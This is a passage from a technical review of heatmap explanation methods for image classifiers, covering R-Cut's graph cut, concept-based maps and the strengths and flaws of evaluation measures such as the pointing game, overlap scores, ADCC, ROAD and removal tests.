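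| Both | 80.09 / 74.89 | 58.79 / 52.67 | 56.91 / 50.12 | 15.69 / 18.77 |

(R-Cut's driving figures differ slightly between the two sets of published results.)

On ImageNet, most of R-Cut's lead over Chefer and colleagues' method in the pointing and box tests comes from adding the cut to the weighting. On the driving photographs, either stage alone achieved nearly the whole lead of about 22 points in the pointing test. The cut alone doesn't use the target class, so a method can evidently do well in that test without class information. The weighting helped much more in the box test, where adding it to the cut raised overlap from 35.33 to 52.67.

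R-Cut's lead also depends on the threshold for linking patches. Niu and colleagues repeated the pointing test on ImageNet with six values:

| Threshold | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 79.33 | 80.09 | 78.29 | 77.92 | 77.24 | 76.75 |

R-Cut's lead over Chefer and colleagues' 77.73 almost disappears at 0.15, and at 0.2 R-Cut is behind. Niu and colleagues justify choosing 0.05 with the same test on which they report the lead. Choe and colleagues had already shown how much apparent progress can come from using hand-drawn boxes to choose a method's settings.

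In an appendix to the preprint, Niu and colleagues examined the images on which R-Cut failed and suggested two causes. One was that the classifier had misclassified some of the images. Excluding misclassified images raised the pointing score from 80.09 to 81.25 and box overlap from 58.79 to 61.01. These gains are small, and the brightest point was still outside the box in almost 19% of the correctly classified images.

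The other cause was that some photographs show several objects but have only one label. In one example, the hand-drawn box surrounded a musical instrument, but the heatmap highlighted a dog, which is also an ImageNet class. The test counts this as a failure, but the heatmap could be correct if the classifier answered "dog". Neither cause involves holes or split objects, which the analysis did not examine.

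### Whether the weighting follows the target class

The weighting stage is supposed to make R-Cut class-specific, but the formula for the weights does not include a target class. In both versions of the paper, the weight of mask i is

w_i = cosine similarity of output(image under mask i) and output(original image)

where each output is the full list of probabilities for all the classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog and a cat gets 0.60 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat", and three masks each keep a different part of it visible:

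| Visible under the mask | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both animals | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Dog only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Cat only | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The weights are the same whether we want to explain "dog" or "cat", and the mask that keeps both animals gets the largest weight. If the classifier were almost certain of "dog", the weights would depend mainly on "dog", but we still couldn't use the formula to get a map for "cat".

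Yet Niu and colleagues show separate heatmaps for a dog and a cat in one photograph, and for an elephant and a zebra in another. They also report different scores for the predicted class and the true class. Their program presumably uses the target class in a way the formula leaves out, so the formula alone is not enough to reproduce the class-specific maps.

Even if the formula included a target class, the weights would affect the graph only if they differed from one another. Suppose each token had just two numbers, one for colour and one for features that all desk parts share. If the desktop is (1, 1) and the drawer is (−0.7, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.17. Halving the weight of the colour number raises the similarity to 0.70, which could keep the desk whole, but halving both weights leaves it at 0.17. So if the 768 weights for an image are nearly equal, the class-weighted graph is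 almost the same as the class-agnostic one.

### Colour, position, sign and background

Niu and colleagues say that the cut takes position, texture and colour into account, and they attribute the split desk to colour. But the graph links patches only by the similarity of their tokens, so colour and position can affect a link only to the extent that the last layer's tokens still contain them. The graph has no term for distance, so patches in opposite corners can link as easily as neighbours.

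Colour is therefore only one possible reason for the split. ImageNet has separate classes for desks, filing cabinets and chests of drawers, so a classifier trained on it may well represent a drawer differently from a desktop. Recolouring the drawer brown and making the heatmap again would help distinguish these explanations.

The low threshold for links may also matter. A threshold of 0.05 would keep all the links in the six-patch example and set them to 1, so every possible division would score 1.2. Real graphs are less uniform because token similarities can be close to zero or negative. But a patch that barely resembles the desktop still gets the same link to it as a nearly identical patch.

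An eigenvector also has no fixed sign. If (1.00, −0.20, −0.66) solves the equation, so does (−1.00, 0.20, 0.66), and a computer may return either. R-Cut treats the parts of the image with numbers at or above the average as the object, so it selects the desktop in the first case but the drawer and the wall in the second, leaving the desktop dark.

The published description does not include a rule for choosing the sign, but the program probably has one, because a pointing score of 80 would be hard to reach with random signs. An obvious rule, choosing the side that contains the number with the largest absolute value, can fail. It would select the desktop when the desktop–drawer similarity is 0.2 but the wall when it is 0.5.

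Niu and colleagues also say that R-Cut eliminates background noise. It does this by setting every patch on the background side of the cut to zero, whatever that patch contributed. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, this could hide the real evidence. It also removes the ranking among background patches, so a masking test that starts with the lowest-scoring pixels has to hide most of them in an arbitrary order.

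### Whether tokens encode which patches belong together

R-Cut assumes that patches of the same object have similar tokens. Recent studies have tested whether vision transformers represent which patches belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes two tokens from a frozen network and predicts whether their patches show the same object. They used scenes from ADE20K, where always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of patch pairs.

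| Network | Training | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Without labels | 90.2% | 78% |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 39% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Images with captions | 82.9% | 65% |
| MAE ViT-Large | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% | 13% |

All the networks have some of this information, but the amount depends on the training. R-Cut takes its tokens from the last layer. In the network trained on ImageNet labels, which is the most similar to the classifier R-Cut explains, the information was clearest well before that layer.

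Li and colleagues tested how the grouping changes with depth by giving DINOv2 an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the cars' red bodywork and the boat's red hull. In middle layers it separated the individual objects, and in later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together. The tokens' positions also became harder to recover in deeper layers, so the last layer may give R-Cut's graph little information about position.

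Grouping by class does little harm to a heatmap for "car", since both cars may be evidence for the class. It could split the desk if the late layers represent drawers and desktops as different classes, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

How tokens are compared also matters. R-Cut compares two tokens by multiplying the numbers at matching positions and adding up the results. A probe restricted to this kind of comparison did worse than one that could combine different positions, even though both learned their weights from labelled objects. R-Cut's weights are chosen for another purpose, so its graph probably misses some of the object information in the tokens.

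This information also fades with distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar probe recognised that two patches came from the same object, and fitted the results with the formula

P(same) = a × e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it settles. In DINOv3, for objects of at least 64 patches, the probability was 0.74 for patches up to three apart and 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. Objects of other sizes gave similar curves, so distance mattered more than size. But large objects contain more distant pairs, and the probe's accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest.

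A dog that fills the picture could therefore have weak links between its head and its tail. A cut may still keep it whole, because the head links to the neck and the neck to the back. But if one connection in this chain is weak, for instance at a collar or a change in fur colour, the optimal cut may run through the dog.

Singal also tested pairs in which one patch was on a part, such as the handle of a mug, and the other was on the rest of the object. The probe grouped these pairs as often as it grouped two patches from the whole object. The tokens may therefore contain the information needed to group a drawer with its desk, even when a simple similarity score separates them. But this experiment covered only two DINO models, and none of Singal's experiments included a transformer trained on class labels.

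Neither study shows that a classifier relies on object grouping. When Li and colleagues scrambled the part of DINOv2's tokens that the probe had used, accuracy in outlining individual objects fell from 35.14% to 28.19%. They caution that they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance, and they did not test classification. Even perfect grouping would show only that the drawer belongs to the desk, and all the evidence in the class token could still come from the desktop.

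### Heatmaps built from concepts

Another approach groups evidence by named visible attributes, such as "yellow beak". *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list attributes for each class, then finds these attributes in images with GroundedSAM, which outlines objects from text descriptions. It drops attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of a class's images or fail a test of how well the outlines cover the object.

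For each remaining attribute, ConEx averages the network's activations over 100 image segments that show it and subtracts the average over 100 segments that show other attributes. The difference gives a weight for each channel, and the weighted sum of the channels shows where the network responds to the attribute. At each location, ConEx then computes

concept score = presence of the attribute × relevance to the target class

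Relevance propagation computes the relevance. The final heatmap is a weighted sum of the maps for all the class's attributes, with more weight on those whose removal lowers the class's probability most. GroundedSAM's outlines help set the channel weights but do not appear in the heatmap, so a colour boundary in an outline does not carry over directly.

ConEx did well in tests on convolutional networks. When Elisha and colleagues revealed pixels in order of importance, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.11 (higher is better), compared with 58.03 for the best of eight other methods. When they deleted pixels in that order, it scored 8.49 (lower is better), compared with 9.53. Combining Grad-CAM with the attribute maps raised Grad-CAM's score for revealing pixels from 54.92 to 58.68, so the attributes also helped a method that does not use relevance propagation.

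ConEx can still create gaps, because a location is bright only if it matches an attribute on the list. On ImageNet, the attributes that passed the filters covered only 37% of the object area on average. If "drawer" is not among the attributes for "desk", the drawer may stay dark even if the classifier relies on it. In a test on artificial birds, ConEx scored higher for completeness than five other methods, but it was given the birds' five body parts in advance. The test therefore does not show what happens when a part is missing from the list.

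Elisha and colleagues say that excluding spurious correlations is an advantage of ConEx, but a faithful heatmap should show any that the classifier relies on.

The attribute weights also have the problem with substitutes described earlier. ConEx hides one attribute at a time, so an attribute gets a low weight if a substitute for it is still visible.

For vision transformers, ConEx can rank the attributes that matter to a class across many images, but it can't yet make heatmaps. Elisha and colleagues explain that attention mixes information between tokens, and that a patch grid can break up something as small as a beak. They also compared attribute representations from three layers of a vision transformer. Those from the middle layer matched new examples of the attributes best (0.54), ahead of the first (0.49) and the last (0.40). This is a further reason to question R-Cut's choice of the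 last layer, although they averaged tokens over whole segments and did not compare individual patches.

### Finding out whether the grouping split the object

When a heatmap splits an object, the best first check is to look at the scores from before the grouping. For R-Cut, this means making a heatmap from the weighted tokens without the cut. If the drawer scores about as high as the desktop in that heatmap but is zero in the finished one, the cut removed it. Slightly changing the threshold, or the number of superpixels in other methods, shows how stable the boundary is.

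Recolouring the drawer to match the desktop tests the effect of colour. If the split disappears but the desk logit stays the same, the grouping was based on colour. If the logit changes too, the classifier is sensitive to the drawer's colour, and the split may reflect a difference that affects its output.

Joining the two parts doesn't show whether the classifier used the drawer, so a tester still has to run the hiding test described earlier on the two parts. If hiding the drawer barely changes the desk logit, whether or not the desktop is visible, the split heatmap was closer to what the classifier used, even if the method split the desk only because of its colours.

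## Checking a heatmap against the object's outline

Hiding parts of a desk to test whether the classifier used the drawer takes several runs per photograph. Many published comparisons use a quicker check: they compare the heatmap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. The drawing contains no information about the classifier, so these scores measure plausibility. The scores also differ in which faults they can detect, and on some of them a heatmap with a large hole gets a perfect score.

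### Points, boxes and outlines

R-Cut's pointing test is a version of the pointing game, which checks only whether the brightest point of the heatmap is on the object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) and allowed a 15-pixel margin around each object so that coarse heatmaps would not be at a disadvantage.

A pointing score means little without a baseline, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the VOC dataset, and on one network the heatmaps from relevance propagation scored slightly lower, at 68.1%. On COCO, where many scenes are crowded, pointing at the centre scored only 27.7%. R-Cut's pointing score on ImageNet is hard to interpret without the centre baseline for that dataset.

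The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a variant called the energy-based pointing game, which uses the whole map. It measures the share of the heat that falls inside the box around the object, as the box measure in the tests of DAVE does.

Overlap measures apply a threshold to the heatmap's scores to get a highlighted region, then compute intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Mask overlap compares the highlighted region with the area inside the object's outline, while box overlap compares the boxes drawn around each.

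Suppose an object fills a square of 10 × 10 patches. The table shows four heatmaps that highlight different parts of it. The two strips are each two patches wide and lie at opposite edges of the object.

| Highlighted patches | Box overlap, box around everything | Box overlap, box around largest piece | Mask overlap | Pieces | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object (100) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
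| Outer ring (36) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Two strips (40) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0 |
| Solid 6 × 6 block (36) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |

All four heatmaps score a hit in the pointing game and have 100% of their heat inside the object, so neither measure detects any of the gaps. The ring has a hole of 64 patches and still gets a perfect box overlap. Mask overlap falls, but it is the same for the ring and the solid block, so it can't distinguish a map with a hole from one that is too small.

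The result for the strips depends on how the tester draws the box. Choe and colleagues draw it around the largest connected piece, which here is a single strip. Their standard measure, MaxBoxAcc, is the percentage of images in which this box overlaps the object's box by at least 0.5, at the threshold that works best for the method. The strips would fail and the ring would pass. A later version of the measure, in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), uses a box around every piece, but each strip's box still overlaps the object's by only 0.20.

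The cut-off at 0.5 loses information too. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that overlaps of 1% and 49.9% both count as failures. It cites a reported MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on a dataset of bird photographs, which makes the task look solved, but the plain overlap is 73.12%.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared ordinary heatmaps with contrastive ones, which subtract, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On difficult VOC images, the contrastive maps scored 72.3% in the pointing game and the ordinary maps 60.4%. But when the maps were used to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive maps failed on 57.0% of the photographs and the ordinary maps on 38.7%. The contrastive maps usually highlighted just the most distinctive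 part of the object, which is enough for pointing but gives a box that is too small.

### Counting pieces and holes

Counting the connected pieces and holes in the highlighted region detects such faults more directly. *Geo-vision* (Faghihi, Saki and Kogbeti-Wongo, 2026) uses these counts to look for damage in photographs of vehicle parts, and its definitions also apply to heatmaps. A piece is a group of highlighted patches connected along edges or at corners. A hole is a group of unhighlighted patches that are connected along edges, with corner contact not counted, and do not reach the border of the image.

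Highlighted patches and dark patches need different rules for whether touching at a corner counts as contact. For example, four highlighted patches can surround one dark patch while touching each other only at their corners. If corners counted as contact for both kinds of patch, the four would form a closed ring with no hole, because the dark patch would be connected to the outside through the corners. If corners counted for neither, the four would be separate pieces that still enclosed a hole.

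A dark area counts as a hole only if an unbroken ring surrounds it. If we remove one patch from the middle of a side of the ring in the table, the dark area grows from 64 to 65 patches, but the hole count drops to zero because the area is now open to the outside. It therefore helps to also report the share of the object that is dark. Some objects have real holes, such as the opening in a mug's handle, so the tester should compare the heatmap's hole count with the outline's.

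Both counts depend on the threshold. Faghihi and colleagues give an example in which a narrow bridge between two regions scores almost exactly 0.5, the threshold. Raising the bridge's score by 0.00000002 merges the two regions into one. They also prove that the counts can't change as long as no score crosses the threshold.

One way to deal with this is to count the holes in a heatmap at every threshold. *Global and local indicators of spatial connectivity for areal data* (2026) defines a similar count for maps of geographical areas, a curve that gives the number of pieces at each threshold. If the ring scores 0.9 and its interior 0.4, the hole exists at every threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.9. If the interior scores 0.85, the hole exists only above 0.85 and up to 0.9, and the difference may be too small to matter.

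### Scores that reward small maps

Other measures give better scores to heatmaps that highlight less. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) argue that a heatmap should contain the minimum set of pixels that explains the prediction. Their complexity score, where lower is better, is the sum of the heatmap's values and can be expressed as a share of the largest possible sum.

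Entropy and the Gini coefficient both measure how concentrated the scores are. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where the p are the scores rescaled to add up to one, and it is low when a few patches have most of the total. The Gini coefficient is close to 1 when a few patches have most of the total and close to 0 when all patches score about the same. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, treat a higher Gini coefficient as a sign that people will find the map easier to understand.

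Here are the scores for the 10 × 10 object in an image of 14 × 14 patches, if highlighted patches score 1 and all others 0:

| Highlighted patches | Mask overlap (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Entropy (lower is better) | Gini (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object | 1.00 | 0.51 | 4.61 | 0.49 |
| Outer ring | 0.36 | 0.18 | 3.58 | 0.82 |
| Solid 6 × 6 block | 0.36 | 0.18 | 3.58 | 0.82 |
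| One patch | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| None | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The map that covers the whole object gets the best mask overlap score, and the empty map gets the best complexity score. A method can't get the best score on both, so reporting only one implies a view on how much of the object a heatmap should cover. The last three columns also don't depend on where the bright patches are, so they would be the same for 36 patches scattered across the background.

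### A combined score and a map that fools it

Poppi and colleagues tried to balance these tendencies by combining complexity with two other measures. For one of these, average drop, the tester multiplies the image by the heatmap, which blackens the image where the map is dark. The tester then records the percentage by which the classifier's confidence falls, and a small drop is good.

Average drop is unreliable on its own because a useless heatmap can score well on it. Poppi and colleagues made a "Fake-CAM" that gives every pixel a score of 1 except one in the corner. Applying it leaves the image almost unchanged, so the average drop on the network VGG-16 was 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method.

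The other measure, coherency, is the correlation between the first heatmap and a second one made from the multiplied image. A good heatmap should stay the same when the parts it marks as irrelevant are removed. But a method that ignores the image also scores 100%, as Fake-CAM did.

The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is bad:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

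Fake-CAM has the worst possible complexity, and its ADCC on VGG-16 was 0.01 out of 100, compared with 81.66 for Score-CAM. An empty map also fails, because the classifier would receive a black image. ADCC was still in use in 2025. *JAFAR* used it to evaluate a method for sharpening a network's features, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* used it as a main measure but warned that such scores may not fully capture how well a map explains a prediction.

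A slightly more sophisticated fake map can still score well on ADCC. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested three trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. One of them, "HalfCAM", gives every pixel 0.5, apart from one pixel at 0 and one at 1 to keep the scale fixed. Multiplying an image by this map only darkens it. HalfCAM's ADCC in the experiment was comparable to that of real methods. If the classifier's confidence doesn't fall and coherency is perfect, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. Poppi and colleagues had measured an ADCC of 75.27 out of 100 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

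### The proposed replacement

Domeniconi and colleagues replace average drop with ROAD, a perturbation test that compares the classifier's confidence after removing the lowest-ranked pixels with its confidence after removing the highest-ranked ones. A map that ranks pixels no better than chance gets a ROAD score near zero. The new combined score is

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

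Both ROAD and ARCC gave all three trivial maps low scores. But ROAD depends only on how the pixels rank by score, so changing the scores without changing that ranking doesn't affect it. When the researchers took the eighth root of every score in a heatmap, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and makes the whole map look bright, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

To find out which measure best identifies good heatmaps, the researchers needed images where they knew which region a heatmap should highlight. They placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background can't help a classifier, and a heatmap that highlights it is wrong. The networks classified the images with about 99% accuracy. The researchers then made heatmaps with ten methods, measured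 how closely each heatmap matched the shape, and checked which evaluation measure correlated best with that match.

ARCC had the highest correlation, though ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds, an existing dataset of artificial birds. Average drop had the lowest correlation of all the measures.

This design rules out background evidence, but it assumes that the classifier uses the whole shape. A network could recognise a triangle from one corner. A faithful map of a corner covering 10% of the triangle would have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the full shape. The experiment therefore counts some gaps as errors even though they correctly mark parts of the shape that the network did not use.

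ARCC also keeps the reward for small maps. If coherency and ROAD were both perfect, the map of the whole 10 × 10 object would get an ARCC of 0.74 and the ring would get 0.93, so the hole would improve the score. Domeniconi and colleagues deliberately included very small shapes in their dataset, so preferring small maps often gives the right answer there. This may partly explain why ARCC did better than ROAD on the shapes but not on the birds.

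The same preference affects their evaluation of RefineCAM, their own method, which multiplies heatmaps from several layers. RefineCAM raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.47 to 0.65 on the ConvNeXt-Tiny network but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny. Multiplication keeps a patch bright only if it is bright in every layer. This removes noise, but it also leaves a hole wherever a patch is dark in even one layer.

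The researchers also tried the geometric mean, which takes a root of the same product. A root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so both versions should have the same ROAD. But plain multiplication got a higher ARCC with four of the five methods they tried, for example 0.74 versus 0.70 for LayerCAM. The difference therefore has to come from coherency and complexity, and multiplication lowers complexity by making intermediate scores smaller.

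### Several measures side by side

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures separately. It examines whether the way a network learns affects the quality of its heatmaps. Besides ordinary training, it covers two forms of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently. Supervised contrastive loss compares each image with all the others in a batch, and triplet loss compares it with one image of the same class and one of another class.

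The table shows their results for Grad-CAM with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of 50 classes with detailed outlines.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Share of heat inside the outline (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Similarity of maps for different classes (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
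| Classifier's accuracy | 89.17% | 85.85% | 82.55% |

Supervised contrastive training gave the most compact maps. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 10.20 corresponds to a heatmap spread evenly over about 54% of the image, and 9.70 to about 33%. But the maps from supervised contrastive training also changed least with the target class, and a single combined score could have hidden this.

Arrighi and colleagues call the two outline measures inconclusive because the results varied so much. The pointing score for ordinary training, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.37, which they describe as the variation between five training runs. But scores for individual images would also have a standard deviation of 0.37 if 84% of them were 1 and the rest were 0, and the other pointing results fit the same pattern. If the reported figures are actually the variation between images, the averages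 are much more certain than they look. With 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.01. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 would still be too small to be meaningful, but the triplet network's fall to 0.67 would probably be real.

The researchers describe the triplet network's heatmaps as "discontinuous and scattered". Entropy can't confirm this, and it ranks those maps above the ones from ordinary training. Counting the separate pieces in each map would have tested that impression directly.

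They also tried Eigen-CAM, which highlights the main pattern in the network's features and is the same for every target class. With ordinary training, it scored 0.83 in the pointing game, almost the same as Grad-CAM, and more of its heat fell inside the outline (0.71 compared with 0.63). Like R-Cut's cut on its own, it did well without using the target class.

Each column also explains a different classifier, which complicates the comparison. If the triplet network relies more on the background, its heatmaps should have less heat inside the outline, and its lower score would be correct.

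### Should a heatmap cover the object?

Niu and colleagues count fuller coverage as an improvement and treat the hole in the dog's chest as an error. Arrighi and colleagues are less strict. They assume that a classifier should focus mainly on the object, and they treat agreement with the outline as one of several qualities of an explanation. Fuller coverage is clearly an improvement in localisation, where methods such as *MinMaxCAM* are meant to find the whole object.

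The best evidence that coverage matters in an explanation is that some denser maps also score better on tests that hide parts of the image. R-Cut did, and so did Leem and Seo's method, though its faithfulness improved far less than its coverage. These averages suggest that some gaps in earlier maps were errors, but they don't show which ones.

Somani and Prasad argue in *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) that heatmaps show what a classifier based its decision on and should not be read as segmentations, which are complete outlines of objects. A heatmap that highlights only a bird's belly can be faithful to the classifier and still be useless for training a system to outline birds.

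They compared nine methods on one ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows three of them. Each cell gives mask overlap, then localisation accuracy, which they took from the pointing-game paper.

| Method | Birds (CUB) | Everyday scenes (VOC) | Underwater scenes (USIS10K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 / 0.96 | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.89 |
| Score-CAM | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.52 / 0.88 |
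| KernelSHAP | 0.31 / 0.82 | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.29 / 0.90 |

KernelSHAP's result for the underwater scenes is the clearest case of a method that usually finds the object but outlines it badly. The methods also produced different maps for the same image. On VOC, the overlap between the Grad-CAM and LIME maps was often below 0.4.

Somani and Prasad then used combined heatmaps as hints for SAM2, a general model for outlining objects. The resulting outlines overlapped with hand-drawn ones by 78.4% on VOC, close to the 79.4% of a system trained on full outlines. They attribute this to SAM2's ability to correct and extend the hints. A complete outline made this way reflects what SAM2 learned about objects, and the classifier may not have used the parts that SAM2 added.

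SAM2's outlines also stood in for the true ones. Measured against them, Grad-CAM's heatmaps covered only 50–60% of the object on VOC, and in many cases at least 30% of the area highlighted by LIME and SHAP was outside the object. But SAM2 got its hints from the heatmaps, so a heatmap that gave it poor hints could also have distorted the outline used to check that heatmap.

This evidence supports the warning against using heatmaps as outlines better than it supports the claim that they show what the classifier based its decision on. Somani and Prasad did not test whether the classifier ignored the parts that the maps left dark, and because the methods disagree, at least some of the maps are a poor guide to which parts it ignored. Somani and Prasad acknowledge that a heatmap can overlap little with the object because the explanation method is flawed or because the classifier is biased and the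 heatmap shows this correctly.

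## Checking a heatmap against the model

To measure a heatmap's faithfulness, a tester has to run the classifier and sometimes change it, which an outline score doesn't require. Researchers hide parts of the image, scramble the classifier's weights, or train a classifier to rely on evidence they planted in the images.

### Removal and insertion

A removal test, also called a deletion test, follows the heatmap's ranking:

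1. Sort the pixels or patches from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few with a neutral filling, such as black, and record the probability of the target class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left of the image.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

When the highest-ranked parts of the image are removed first, a small area under the probability curve is good, because the probability should fall quickly if those parts matter. Reverse removal starts with the lowest-ranked parts, so a large area is good. An insertion test starts with a black or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a large area is good here too.

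These tests don't detect the same gaps. In the head-and-chest example, two removals leave a probability of 0.90 for a map that ranks the head first and the chest last, but 0.20 for one that ranks both at the top. Insertion starting with the head reaches 0.94 for either map, so it misses the gap. Reverse removal nearly misses it too, because hiding the chest hardly changes the probability while the head is visible.

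The order of removal also affects how well the test detects class-agnostic maps. Su and Luo removed all 196 patches one at a time from pictures containing two classes. When they started with the brightest patches, the area was 0.714 for attention rollout and 0.469 for BiCAM, their class-specific method. In the reverse order, the areas were much closer, at 0.862 and 0.931. This is probably because rollout ranks many patches of the other object near the top, and hiding those has little effect on the target class's score.

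Removal and insertion are still standard tests. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to a model that gives text answers to questions about images, and measures how likely the model's original answer still is after 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels change.

### The problem of unnatural images

The main objection to these tests is that a half-blackened photograph is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so the probability may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper add that a network may mistake black pixels for another object (*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, 2024). In their removal tests on convolutional networks, the probability moved in the expected direction in only 65% of steps. Some of the other changes may be legitimate, since hiding evidence against a class should raise its probability.

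Removal tests can make a useless heatmap look good. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, removed pixels from a photograph of a bird in the order given by each of three maps, one of them random. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9 with all three maps. Across three datasets, random maps scored about as well as real methods on the usual removal measures, and better than some. In Nieradzik and colleagues' removal tests, where lower scores are better, a random map averaged 0.302 and Grad-CAM 0.310.

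Random maps don't always do this well. They came last on every measure for every dataset tested in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025). The difference may be that the tests in that paper remove whole patches, which leaves the remaining patches intact, whereas removing random pixels damages every part of the dog from the first step.

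One reply to the objection is to use a less jarring filling, such as the image's average colour or a blurred copy. But a blurred dog may still be recognisable, so blurring can leave some of the evidence in place.

Another reply is to retrain, as in ROAR, a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images too, trains a new network on them, and measures how much accuracy falls. The damaged images are then no longer unfamiliar to the network, but it can learn to recognise dogs by their legs if the heads are missing. Its accuracy could therefore stay high even if the original network relied on the head.

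### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid hiding anything. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, and their test changes each value by 1:

change to pixel value i = sign of ∂L/∂x_i

L is the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. The changes are invisible to a person, but together they often make the classifier give a different answer. The tester then undoes them in the order given by the heatmap. If the map is good, the probability should quickly return to its original value.

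The researchers compared this test with the older ones on all 15 combinations of three datasets and five convolutional networks. They ranked 14 heatmap methods along with two maps that should do badly: a random map and the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier. The last column shows how similar a test's rankings were across the 15 combinations, where 1 means identical.

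| Test | Random map came last | Edge detector came second to last | Steps in the expected direction | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 65% | 0.24 |
| Insertion into a black image | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 67% | 0.35 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 65% | 0.43 |
| Changes of one step | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 97% | 0.47 |

The new test is the only one that always ranks the two bad maps last, but it favours heatmaps made from gradients. For such small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the gradients' absolute values, so undoing the changes at the pixels with the largest gradients lowers the loss most. A gradient heatmap ranks pixels by almost the same quantity. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first in the new test with 0.562, and plain gradients came second with 0.544.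 In the blurred insertion test, plain gradients did worse than every other real method.

The test also measures only where tiny changes affect the classifier most, not what the classifier would do if the dog's chest were removed from the image. Nieradzik and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

### Maps that produce the evidence themselves

A heatmap can also do well in a perturbation test because its own pattern influences the classifier. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines maps produced by an optimiser. Without constraints on the optimiser, its maps made networks classify a completely black image as the target class in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on which of six networks was used. With the paper's proposed constraint, the rate was 0.1% or less. Testing maps on a blank image is therefore a useful precaution when a method optimises them against the classifier's output.

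### SaCo

Removal tests hide parts of an image cumulatively. In a photo of an elephant, for example, the elephant is already hidden when the test hides the sky. Wu and colleagues object that this mixes the effects of different parts. Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), hides one group of pixels at a time and restores it before hiding the next.

The tester sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. The score of a group, s(G), is the sum of its pixels' scores. The tester fills each group in turn with the image's average colour and records how far the probability falls. Every pair of groups, with G_i the higher-scoring one, then gets a weight:

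- w_ij = s(G_i) − s(G_j) if hiding G_i lowers the probability at least as much as hiding G_j
- w_ij = −(s(G_i) − s(G_j)) otherwise

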